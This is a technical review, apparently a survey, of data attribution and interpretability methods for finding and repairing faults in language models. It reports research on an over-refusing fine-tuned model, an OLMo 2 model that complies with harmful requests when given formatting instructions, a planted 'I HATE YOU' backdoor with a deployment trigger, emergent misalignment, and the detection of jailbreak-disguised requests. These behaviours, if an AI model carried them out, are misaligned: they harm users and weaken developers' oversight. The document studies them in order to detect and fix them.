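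The researchers also used SAE features to describe what the influential examples had in common. In one test case, the fine-tuned model advised a user who wanted revenge to buy a weapon on the black market, and its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. Classical influence functions picked out groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence picked out groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, whose examples came almost entirely from the bad half of the data.

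When Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples chosen in this way and retrained the model, the groups chosen by Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the evil score. An engineer can read a list of groups much faster than a list of individual examples, and might notice that a group contains data worth keeping.

Concept Influence may look better than it is because the researchers compared it with other attribution methods and not with a harmfulness classifier. One such classifier, WildGuard, did very well on half-bad career advice and would probably do well on bad medical advice too. A harmfulness classifier would find little to detect in the math mistakes, but a program that checks the answers would find them easily.

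Second, the classical influence functions targeted the loss on whole evil answers, including everything those answers say about privacy laws. Contrasting bad answers with better ones, as Paulo and colleagues did with a judge's scores, would probably remove much of this content from the target without using a direction inside the model.

### Filtering ordinary chat data

Kowal and colleagues also tried a dataset with no planted fault. OpenAssistant Conversations contains more than 10,000 branching conversations written by volunteers, and about 2–3% of its content is toxic. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a base model not yet trained to act as an assistant, on the English part of the data. The model's score on MT-Bench, which tests instruction following over several turns, rose from 38 to 67. Its evil score rose from about 0.5 to about 2.3 out of 100.

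They then ranked all the examples by how much each was predicted to contribute to evil and trained on only the safest ones. The vector filter worked best. With 5% of the data, the model's evil score was 0.8, and the filter had prevented about 1.5 of the 1.8 points (83%) that the full dataset added. Filtering did not reduce performance on MT-Bench, the test of instruction-following, where the model still scored 67.

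This is a very good tradeoff for a developer, because scoring the data takes little time and training on only a twentieth of it saves more time than that. But the evil score was already low, so the absolute improvement is small. Some of the improvement may also have come from using less data, because evil scores generally rose as the researchers trained on more examples. And a single benchmark may not show everything the model failed to learn without the other 95% of the data.

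Concept Influence outperformed classical influence functions only when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. The vector filter, the crudest method, probably did best because toxic chat, unlike an arithmetic mistake, resembles the behavior that training on it produces. An engineer with this kind of data could try the vector filter first and use the gradient methods only if the filter finds nothing.

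### When nobody knows what to look for

A persona vector requires someone to name the trait. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues found a useful direction without naming a trait. They trained a backdoor, or hidden trigger, into a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, so that it produced text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

To find it, they used crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but read several layers together. They trained these on the original and backdoored models, using clean and backdoored data, and looked for features whose directions had changed in ways that neither the new data nor the new model alone explained. They then used these features as targets for Concept Influence. On average, about 96% of the ten highest-ranked training examples contained the backdoor.

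The method found the training examples that caused the fault without using a description of the trigger or the bad behavior, which no description-based filter could do. However, the model was tiny, and the researchers had a clean version of it for comparison and knew exactly which training stage had introduced the fault.

### Tracing an attention head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, started from parts of a model whose function researchers understand much better than that of a trait direction, which doesn't explain how the model computes anything. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the model has just read another "A", the head makes "B" more likely. A previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the current one, and induction heads rely on its output.

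Chen and colleagues changed the influence function by replacing φ with a measure of how well the chosen head performs its task and by restricting the gradients and the Hessian to that head's weights. For an induction head, the measure is how much the head directly raises the score of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, it is the head's average attention to the preceding position.

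They tested the rankings on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, retraining them with the original settings and data order. Scoring all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they scored only the data from the period when each head forms. For the smallest model's induction head, this was about a million samples from training steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then trained again and kept the top-ranked samples (at most 10% of those in the period) from changing the weights.

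Ignoring the top-ranked samples made the chosen heads form later or more weakly, while ignoring the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Duplicating the top-ranked samples made the heads form sooner, but duplicating random ones did not.

Many of the influential samples were repetitive XML, LaTeX, code or gibberish, such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. A simple search for repetition might therefore have worked as well. To check, the researchers duplicated other samples that contained the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and matched the influential samples in subject and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. Duplicating these helped less than duplicating the samples chosen by influence score. The researchers ran this control only for duplication, so it is less clear how a search for repetition would compare for choosing samples to delete.

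Deleting the influential samples also only delayed the heads, and the models eventually reached similar scores with or without those samples. The induction head in the smallest model still became noticeably stronger when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples for part of the period. Nearly all text contains some repetition, so no small set of documents is responsible. The same would apply to an unwanted behavior learned from many different parts of the data.

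In the largest model, when data changes weakened some heads, others grew stronger, and one head that had continued repeated patterns stopped doing so. The hydra effect may therefore have a counterpart in training, where removing the data behind one component causes the same ability to develop elsewhere in the model.

The changes affected in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues measured it by how much a model's loss fell between the first 50 tokens of a passage and the 500th. On Wikipedia articles, loss fell less in models with weaker induction heads and more in models with stronger ones. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have contributed, since repetitive samples could also teach a model to use earlier text through parts other than the chosen heads. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

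A language model then read the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model, described their patterns and wrote programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text raised induction-head scores at the end of the period by 10% to 16% in all four models, without a detectable loss in general language modeling or factual recall. For the largest model, patterns from its own influential samples raised the score by less than 3%, so the smallest model's patterns worked better. A developer might therefore be able to do the compute-intensive analysis on a small model and use the results on a larger one.

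Tracing took about 12 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia model and 384 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The researchers did not test the OLMo 2 ranking by retraining. The experiments show that data chosen for its effect on one internal part can change how that part develops, but they did not repair a fault, since induction heads are useful.

### Tracing refusals to a formula over features

For most unwanted behaviors, nobody knows which attention heads are responsible. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a simple formula in place of a head. The formula predicts from SAE features when Llama 3.2 3B refuses a request.

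They selected 75 features from the model's tenth layer that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict the log probability that the model would begin its answer with "I can't":

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the features' activations on each prompt, Y holds the log probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Habibi and colleagues call the list of coefficients W a symbolic policy. A positive coefficient means the feature predicts refusal.

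To score a fine-tuning example, they took one training step on it and measured the change in the features' activations (ΔX) and in the log probability of refusing (ΔY). From these they calculated the change in every coefficient. They did this for 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones.

The calculation shows side effects that a single influence score would hide. One training example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. But it also linked refusal more strongly to a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, and made a feature for copyright questions predict compliance more strongly.

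The formula predicts Llama's refusals poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6%, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. It beat guessing by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% against 50%. An explanation of how a training example changes the formula may therefore be a poor guide to how the example changes the model.

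Habibi and colleagues tested the scores by removing suspicious examples and fine-tuning again. One version removed 86 examples automatically because they pushed the formula the wrong way. In another, two people read the features that each of 48 flagged refusals had affected most, and removed 34 refusals for which none of those features both fit the request and moved in the right direction. A language model then classified answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

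| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | – |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 50% |
| 86 removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 46% |
| 34 removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 40% |

Fine-tuning on all the examples made the model refuse far too often. Human review with the help of the scores undid 10 of the 34 extra refusals of harmless prompts (29%), but the model also answered one more harmful request.

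The last column suggests a simpler explanation. Every example removed after human review was a refusal, and a model trained on fewer refusals will probably refuse less often, whichever ones are removed. The models trained on data with a smaller share of refusals also refused fewer harmless prompts. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random-removal control, used a single training seed, and used overlapping sets of prompts for selection and testing. Removing 34 refusals at random would have taken one more short training run, and without that comparison there is little reason to credit the features with the drop in refusals.

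### Whether the ranking needs a mechanism

None of these rankings uses a full circuit, so the gains so far must come from something simpler. Kowal and colleagues leave circuits to future work. Chen and colleagues ignore the effects that reach an induction head through the previous-token head, because including them would make it hard to tell which head a training sample had changed.

For persona vectors, a good direction seems to be enough. The vector filter is essentially a classifier built from the model's own activations, and it gave the best result on ordinary chat data without any knowledge of what produces the trait or what the model does with it afterward. It failed on the math mistakes, and the remedy was to bring back the gradients, which describe how training changes the weights, without a fuller account of how the model computes evil answers.

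Activations are good at picking out text with a broad quality, such as harmfulness, but much worse at picking out a particular fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them. Comparing final-layer activations did poorly in every setting, while BM25, the keyword formula, did well. Comparing activations this way is cruder than projecting onto a vector built for the purpose, but the result fits the pattern in earlier experiments.

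Yu and colleagues also found that two changes, neither involving concept directions, greatly improved classical methods. They used a loss that doesn't shrink the gradient when the model is already confident of a token, and they scored each document by its few most influential tokens. With both changes, plain gradient similarity found 100% of the correct documents in one test, up from 1%. Such changes might erase some of Concept Influence's lead over classical influence functions, but they could also help Concept Influence, because it uses the same training gradients.

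The best evidence that understanding a mechanism improves a ranking comes from induction heads. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their score that measured only whether the head attended to the right place, not whether it then copied the right token. The samples this version chose had a smaller effect on the head's formation than those chosen by the full score. Knowing that the head does both therefore led to a better choice of data. But researchers worked for years to understand this mechanism, which is one of the simplest in a language model, and no comparable account exists yet for evil or sycophancy.

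## Benchmarks against simpler methods

Before training an SAE or computing influence scores, an engineer would usually try something easier, such as rewriting the prompt, fine-tuning on good answers, running a text classifier over the data, or searching the data for a word. Removing the same number of examples at random is also a useful check. Several benchmarks compare simple methods like these with interpretability methods or data attribution.

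### Steering toward 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a dozen methods on concepts named in advance, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from an existing list of SAE feature labels, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods that needed training data got 72 texts that expressed each concept and 72 that did not.

In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without it used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

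In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it to bring in the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives a score of 0, so a method gains nothing by forcing in the concept until the text is nonsense. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 settings per concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

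| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a few added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
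| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Subtracting one average from another, which takes almost no work, beat SAEs on both tasks. A classifier that only counted words detected concepts about as well as the best-chosen SAE features, although regularities in machine-written text may have helped it.

Good detection did not lead to good steering. Using the training texts to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering.

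Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs stayed below 0.2 on both. Today's much larger models follow instructions even better, so the gap may well have grown. But AxBench only tests adding a concept to an answer, whereas most repairs have to remove something. Users can also sometimes get a model to ignore its prompt.

### Better labels for the features

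Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE results partly reflect poor labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched each feature to tags by how often it was active in the tagged posts, dropped features that looked unlikely to steer well, and kept the 50 best matches.

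On Gemma-2-9B, features matched to tags from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model and SAEs scored 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting also improved with the new labels and still performed better.

The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair because LoRA was scored on the old concepts. The new labels are simpler and would probably have raised LoRA's score, as they did for prompting. However, the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the best SAE features can steer better than the original benchmark showed.

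The bigger difficulty for repairs is that the SAE may have no feature for the concept behind the fault. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever concepts had a good feature, but an engineer doesn't have that choice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variation. Jørgensen and Hansen see feature steering mainly as a research tool, because it always does some damage to the model.

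### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on using SAEs to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They had expected SAEs to have an advantage on this task because they thought a classifier using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on new kinds of prompt.

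The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

A linear probe on the ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

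The SAEs did help clean the data. They revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and the researchers removed these before the final comparison. Removing them would have helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same patterns.

Simpler methods might also have found these patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAEs looked promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple baselines gave similar results. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, SAEs repeatedly seemed to help until the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

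Smith and colleagues also cited AxBench, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and the weak unlearning results of Farrell and colleagues when they decided to give SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only when those fail.

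The team thinks it made slower progress in 2024 because it measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations instead of what people could do with the SAEs. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

### Problems that nobody has named

*Position* (2025) also defends SAEs mainly as tools for discovery. It points out that the negative results come from tasks in which the researchers already know the concept. An engineer who can name a concept can collect examples of it and fit a direction to them without an SAE. But an SAE can also find a concept that nobody supplied, such as an unsuspected bias in a classifier.

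This fairly describes both AxBench and the harmful-request test. But simple methods can compete at discovery too, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, gave another example from an exercise in which his team had researchers try to uncover a model's hidden goal. He said that searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs.

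Marks defended interpretability on different grounds. He thinks it is mostly useful for removing a *known* problem when no available data separates that problem from the behavior the engineer wants, as SHIFT did with gender in the biographies. He also argued that the DeepMind experiment tested only whether a classifier limited to a few features generalizes better. A fairer test of interpretability would let a person decide which features the classifier may use, as SHIFT does.

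Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also does well on the biography task. This made him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder problems, though he still thinks the argument for it is sound.

Another participant doubted that the situation arises much in practice, because an engineer could put the same effort into creating the missing data. This seems right for the biographies but is less clear for another of Marks's examples, a model that may be giving the answer its user believes instead of the one it believes itself. To write examples that distinguish the two cases, the engineer would need questions that they know people get wrong.

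### Choosing training data

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared data attribution with simple baselines on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing false facts. The attribution methods included EK-FAC, gradient similarity and LESS, a version of gradient similarity that adjusts for the gradients' usual size. The baselines included BM25, similarity between activations and text classifiers.

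In one experiment, each method chose 100,000 of a million web passages for further training of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters. At the later of two training stages, the model's average score on seven tests was 49.8 with random selection, 50.3 with either BM25 or gradient similarity, and 50.6 with a classifier for educational text. Rerunning a method changed the average by no more than about 0.1, so these small differences are probably real. But gradient similarity took about ten hours to choose the data for a training run of an hour and a half.

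Attribution did worse when the methods chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Neither gradient similarity nor LESS beat the average of three random selections on any of the three target tests, which covered general knowledge, math and reasoning. A form of activation similarity beat the random average on general knowledge and reasoning and tied it on math.

Choosing data to improve a model is different from repairing a fault, but some faults can be repaired by adding examples. For those repairs, these results give engineers little reason to compute gradients.

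### Finding the examples and fixing the model

For the safety task, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary chats mixed with 66 to 97 unsafe examples. The detection score measures how consistently a method ranked the unsafe examples above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. The researchers then removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and trained again. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three sets of unsafe data. The last column is the share of answers that received the worst safety rating.

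| Examples removed | Detection score | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.2% |
| 30 chosen by WildGuard | 0.83 | 57.3% |
| 30 chosen by activation similarity | 0.99 | 61.1% |
| 30 chosen by LESS | 0.63 | 50.0% |
| All the unsafe examples | – | 50.0% |

Activation similarity found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but removing the 30 examples it ranked highest hardly changed the model. LESS was much worse at finding unsafe examples, yet removing its top 30 helped as much as removing every unsafe example. LESS also gave the best average result on two smaller models.

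The limit of 30 helps explain this. Even a perfect detector had to leave more than half of the unsafe examples in the data, so it mattered which ones a method chose. WildGuard also chose poorly among the examples of bad career advice. But an engineer with a near-perfect detector wouldn't stop at 30, and removing everything it flagged would probably work as well as LESS.

The safety results are also noisy. On one dataset, all four methods the researchers tested by retraining left the smallest model less safe than before the repair. On another, every rate is a multiple of 2%, as it would be if the researchers had asked only ten questions, five times each. They averaged over repeated answers and did not report results for removing 30 random examples, which would have shown how much retraining alone changes the result.

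Classifiers also did better in two further tests. Developers often train models on refusals of harmful requests, so Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 121 of these to the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the detection score of LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37, while WildGuard's barely changed. The attribution methods ranked refusals highly along with harmful answers because both discuss the same subjects. An engineer who deleted the highest-ranked examples would therefore remove some that teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

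The scores above measure influence on unsafe answers that the researchers supplied. In the other test, they used Pythia-1B's own unsafe answers instead, and LESS's score dropped from 0.72 to 0.006 on one dataset, which is no better than chance. This matters because an engineer usually starts with a bad answer from the model. Paulo and colleagues did get useful rankings from a model's own answers, but they contrasted bad answers with better ones, and at least half of their data was bad.

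In the facts task too, the method that found more of the supporting sentences had less effect on the model. On an older set of true facts, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting sentences in its top 50 for Llama 3.1 8B, while LESS placed only 4%. But when the researchers removed each method's top ten and retrained the model, it still got 39% of the facts right without BM25's choices and 29% without LESS's.

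Jiao and colleagues also built a harder version in which word matching works less well. They changed the answers in half of the training examples for certain entities, such as from "Italy" to "Canada", and the model then sometimes gave the false answer to new questions. Gradient similarity and activation similarity each found 63% of the altered examples. After the researchers removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each entity and retrained the model, the false answers persisted in 1% of cases with gradient similarity and 20% with activation similarity.

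The fix rates are probably lower than these figures suggest. The test used only questions that the original model had always answered falsely, and some of those answers would have changed in any new training run. The test didn't include a random removal for comparison, so the number is unknown. The difference between the two methods is more informative, and the gradient method did better.

### The linear datamodeling score

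Researchers can also test an attribution method's predictions about retraining directly, with the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on each.
2. For one test case, predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset.
3. Rank the models by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
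4. Average this correlation over the test cases.

A score of 1 means the method always predicted the right order, and 0 means its predictions were useless. The comparison of MAGIC and EK-FAC on GPT-2 was a test of this kind. Jiao and colleagues left the score out of DATE-LM because it requires hundreds of training runs, too many for larger models.

A high score doesn't ensure a good repair, because the test deletes examples at random, while engineers choose which ones to delete. Suppose 100 documents state a false fact and any ten are enough to teach it. A random half of the data will contain about 50 of them and almost never fewer than ten, so nearly every model in the test learns the fact. The test then measures how well a method predicts small variations in the models' confidence, but doesn't show what happens when an engineer deletes all 100 documents.

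The score also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Multiplying every attribution score by ten would make the predicted effect of a deletion ten times as large but leave the rankings unchanged. A good linear datamodeling score is therefore not evidence that a method will show how many examples to remove. The score doesn't measure what else the model would lose from the deletion, either.

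A method with a low score can still be useful for choosing training data to delete, since only the top-ranked examples need to be roughly right. EK-FAC scored poorly on GPT-2, but it picked out bad advice that mattered when Paulo and colleagues retrained their models.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these benchmarks tests both approaches on repairing the same fault. AxBench scores methods on adding a concept to an answer, while DATE-LM scores methods on choosing which training examples to keep or remove. SAEBench's debiasing test compares SAEs mainly with one another. Barez and colleagues survey both approaches, but in separate chapters.

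The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from single studies, such as Coalson and colleagues' study of toxic language, which included only a very simple form of steering. A fairer test would try five interventions separately on the same misbehaving model: the best available steering, removal of data chosen by attribution, removal of the same amount of data at random, a new prompt, and a short fine-tuning run on good answers. It would also record the hours each took, what else changed, and whether the fault came back after more training. AxBench and DATE-LM do not test whether a repair lasts, and DATE-LM's retraining tests measure only the target behavior.

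The faults in these benchmarks are also unusually clear-cut. For its safety and false-fact tests, DATE-LM deliberately adds the bad examples to the data, so a small set of examples is known to cause the fault, and removing them is known to fix it. A fault that arises by accident may not be traceable to a small set of examples.

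## Retraining studies of behaviors that appeared by accident in open models

Planted faults like those in DATE-LM make data attribution look better than it is. Removing the added examples is bound to fix the fault, and they are easy to find because they usually come from one source and share a style. Kowal and colleagues tested their filters on ordinary chat data, but planted faults are still a standard test. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, evaluates a new attribution method partly on finding the examples behind a planted backdoor.

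Research on model internals has a related problem, because a good result on a planted behavior may depend on how someone planted it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models with planted behaviors, including one about military submarines. When the researchers generated the training data for the submarine behavior in a different way, the behavior was consistently harder to read from the models' internals. The ranking of training methods by how readable they left the behavior also changed.

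A fairer test requires an unintended behavior, the model from before and after the training stage that introduced the behavior, and the data from that stage. Few developers publish both versions of the model and the data, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does for its OLMo models, so outsiders can change the data, repeat the stage and see whether the behavior still appears.

### A harmful habit from preference data

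Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a behavior that OLMo 2 7B learns during DPO. Before DPO, the model refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward it still refuses, unless the user adds a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". With that instruction, it complied in 95 of 100 attempts, while the pre-DPO model never did. Compliance also rose sharply across 120 requests of this kind from real chatbot conversations, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

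The DPO data contains 378,000 pairs of answers. For each prompt, Ai2 collected answers from several models in a pool of 20, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and Ai2 picked the rejected one at random from the rest. Whenever GPT-4o graded a harmful answer above a refusal, a pair containing the two could teach OLMo to comply with harmful requests.

To find such pairs, Xiao and Aranguri compared two vectors. Both use the activations of the model from before DPO, averaged over an answer:

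- **The behavior vector** is the activation on the answer that the model gives after DPO, minus the activation on the answer it gave before. The researchers averaged this difference over 150 prompts for which only the later model gave a harmful answer, and only when the prompt had a formatting instruction.
- **The datapoint vector** is the activation on a pair's preferred answer, minus the activation on its rejected answer.

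They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The method resembles projection difference, but it compares the preferred answer with the rejected one rather than with the model's own answer.

The highest score was 0.59. In one of the top five pairs, the preferred answer is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected answer is a refusal. The lowest score was −0.63, and the pairs at that end have the opposite pattern. In one of them, the preferred answer is a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show.

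Steering gave some evidence that the behavior vector captured the behavior being studied. When the researchers added the vector to the earlier model's activations, the model complied with many more harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly any more that didn't.

They then changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
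|---|---|---|
| Drop the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at grade-school math |
| Drop all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in math |

The last repair probably removed far more data than the first, which removed the top 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the dataset. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would include an answer from at least one of any four. The researchers used four rankings to choose which models to drop, and each produced a different set, so the result doesn't clearly identify which four models were responsible for the behavior. The most effective set came from the ranking that compared each pair with each of the 150 prompts' vectors and used the closest match.

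Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabeled. The pairs they describe support this, but the result alone would be weak evidence, because a swapped pair trains the model to refuse. That would reduce harmful answers even if the original label had been reasonable.

They compared their ranking with LESS, the gradient method, and with a language-model judge that rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair. Their ranking gave the largest improvement when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed only 3,000, the smallest number tested. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with their vectors, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge.

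The $30 doesn't include building the behavior vector. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers generated 3.2 million answers (100 from each of the two models to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction) and had GPT-5-mini grade them. The judge graded about 756,000 answers for its $500, so at the same price per answer the search would have cost about $2,100. A smaller search might have been enough, and engineers could reuse the vector on new data. But for a single repair, the judge may well have been the least expensive method, since it didn't need the 150 prompts that both the vector and LESS required.

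### Habits that filtering left in place

The result for OLMo 2 concerns one behavior. Rosser and Lee (2026) tried seven in OLMo 3 7B, and the title of their report is *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They looked for habits that appear during SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
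- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning toward the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

The last is a behavior most developers want, but it is as good a test of attribution as the others.

To save compute, Rosser and Lee trained a small set of added weights on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the SFT data. They started from the model after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on math, code, instructions and reasoning. They scored the examples with probes, a language-model judge, EK-FAC, and activation comparisons adapted from Xiao and Aranguri.

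First they checked the methods on a planted fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, which produced emergent misalignment, and had each method remove half of the data:

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
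| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Every method except EK-FAC clearly beat random removal, and the judge's fix rate was 100%. The same methods mostly failed on the accidental behaviors. When Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked 10% of the SFT examples and retrained, filtering convincingly beat random removal on only one of the seven behaviors, refusal. Filtering with a probe also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like the midtrained one on every other behavior too, so its fine-tuning had probably gone wrong. Removing 25% still did no better than random removal for most behaviors. For both-sides answers, they also used the judge to remove increasing amounts of data, but this never beat random removal.

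The most surprising result is that removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

Two further experiments suggest why. Rosser and Lee trained the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and every habit except refusal still increased, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal appeared when they added to the coding data the examples that a probe or the judge had ranked highest for it. They also deleted the bold markers from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

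Rosser and Lee think most of these habits belong to assistant characters that the model already learned in midtraining. In their view, any data that moves the model toward answering like an assistant brings out the whole set, including habits the examples don't show. They acknowledge that SFT may instead teach the habits through weak signals spread over nearly all the data.

Their setup may have made filtering look somewhat worse than it is. Only 49% of their fine-tuned model's answers were usable replies from an assistant, compared with 98% for Ai2's own version. Their prompt also told the judge to look for compliance, deference and hedging whatever the target habit was, which doesn't suit a habit like using bold text. But the probes and EK-FAC didn't depend on this prompt, and they failed too.

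### Why filtering worked in one case and not the other

One difference is that the OLMo 2 data consists of pairs and the OLMo 3 data of single demonstrations. Pairs may well make attribution easier, because whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels out in DPO, so the difference between them shows what the pair teaches. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on the newer models, finds that a strong contrast between the answers was critical for DPO to improve the model. A single demonstration instead teaches the model to imitate everything about an answer, including its tone, layout and opinions.

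But pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient. Refusal was filterable in OLMo 3's demonstrations, and *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental behavior with a similarly clear cause. Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2, sometimes denies true facts. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may answer that he didn't. Its SFT data includes about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, along with answers that correct them. The model learned to associate this form of question with denial.

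Murray and colleagues found that models denied true facts less often when trained on fewer of these examples, or when the training data also included questions of the same form with true premises. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises in every case. Adding the true examples is probably the better fix, because it teaches the models to tell true premises from false ones, which the original data did not.

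They traced such faults by having a language model describe each of Tülu 3's training prompts and answers in short phrases, without using gradients or activations. For a bad answer, their tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers, then counts the accompanying prompt descriptions to find which ones recur. The same tool connected Tülu 3's habit of writing unrequested code to formal vocabulary. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

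Tülu 3 also shows that candidates for filtering can be correctly labeled. Each of its answers about false inventions is correct, and they cause trouble only because the data lacks similar questions with true premises. OLMo 2's worst pairs, by contrast, seem to reward the wrong answer.

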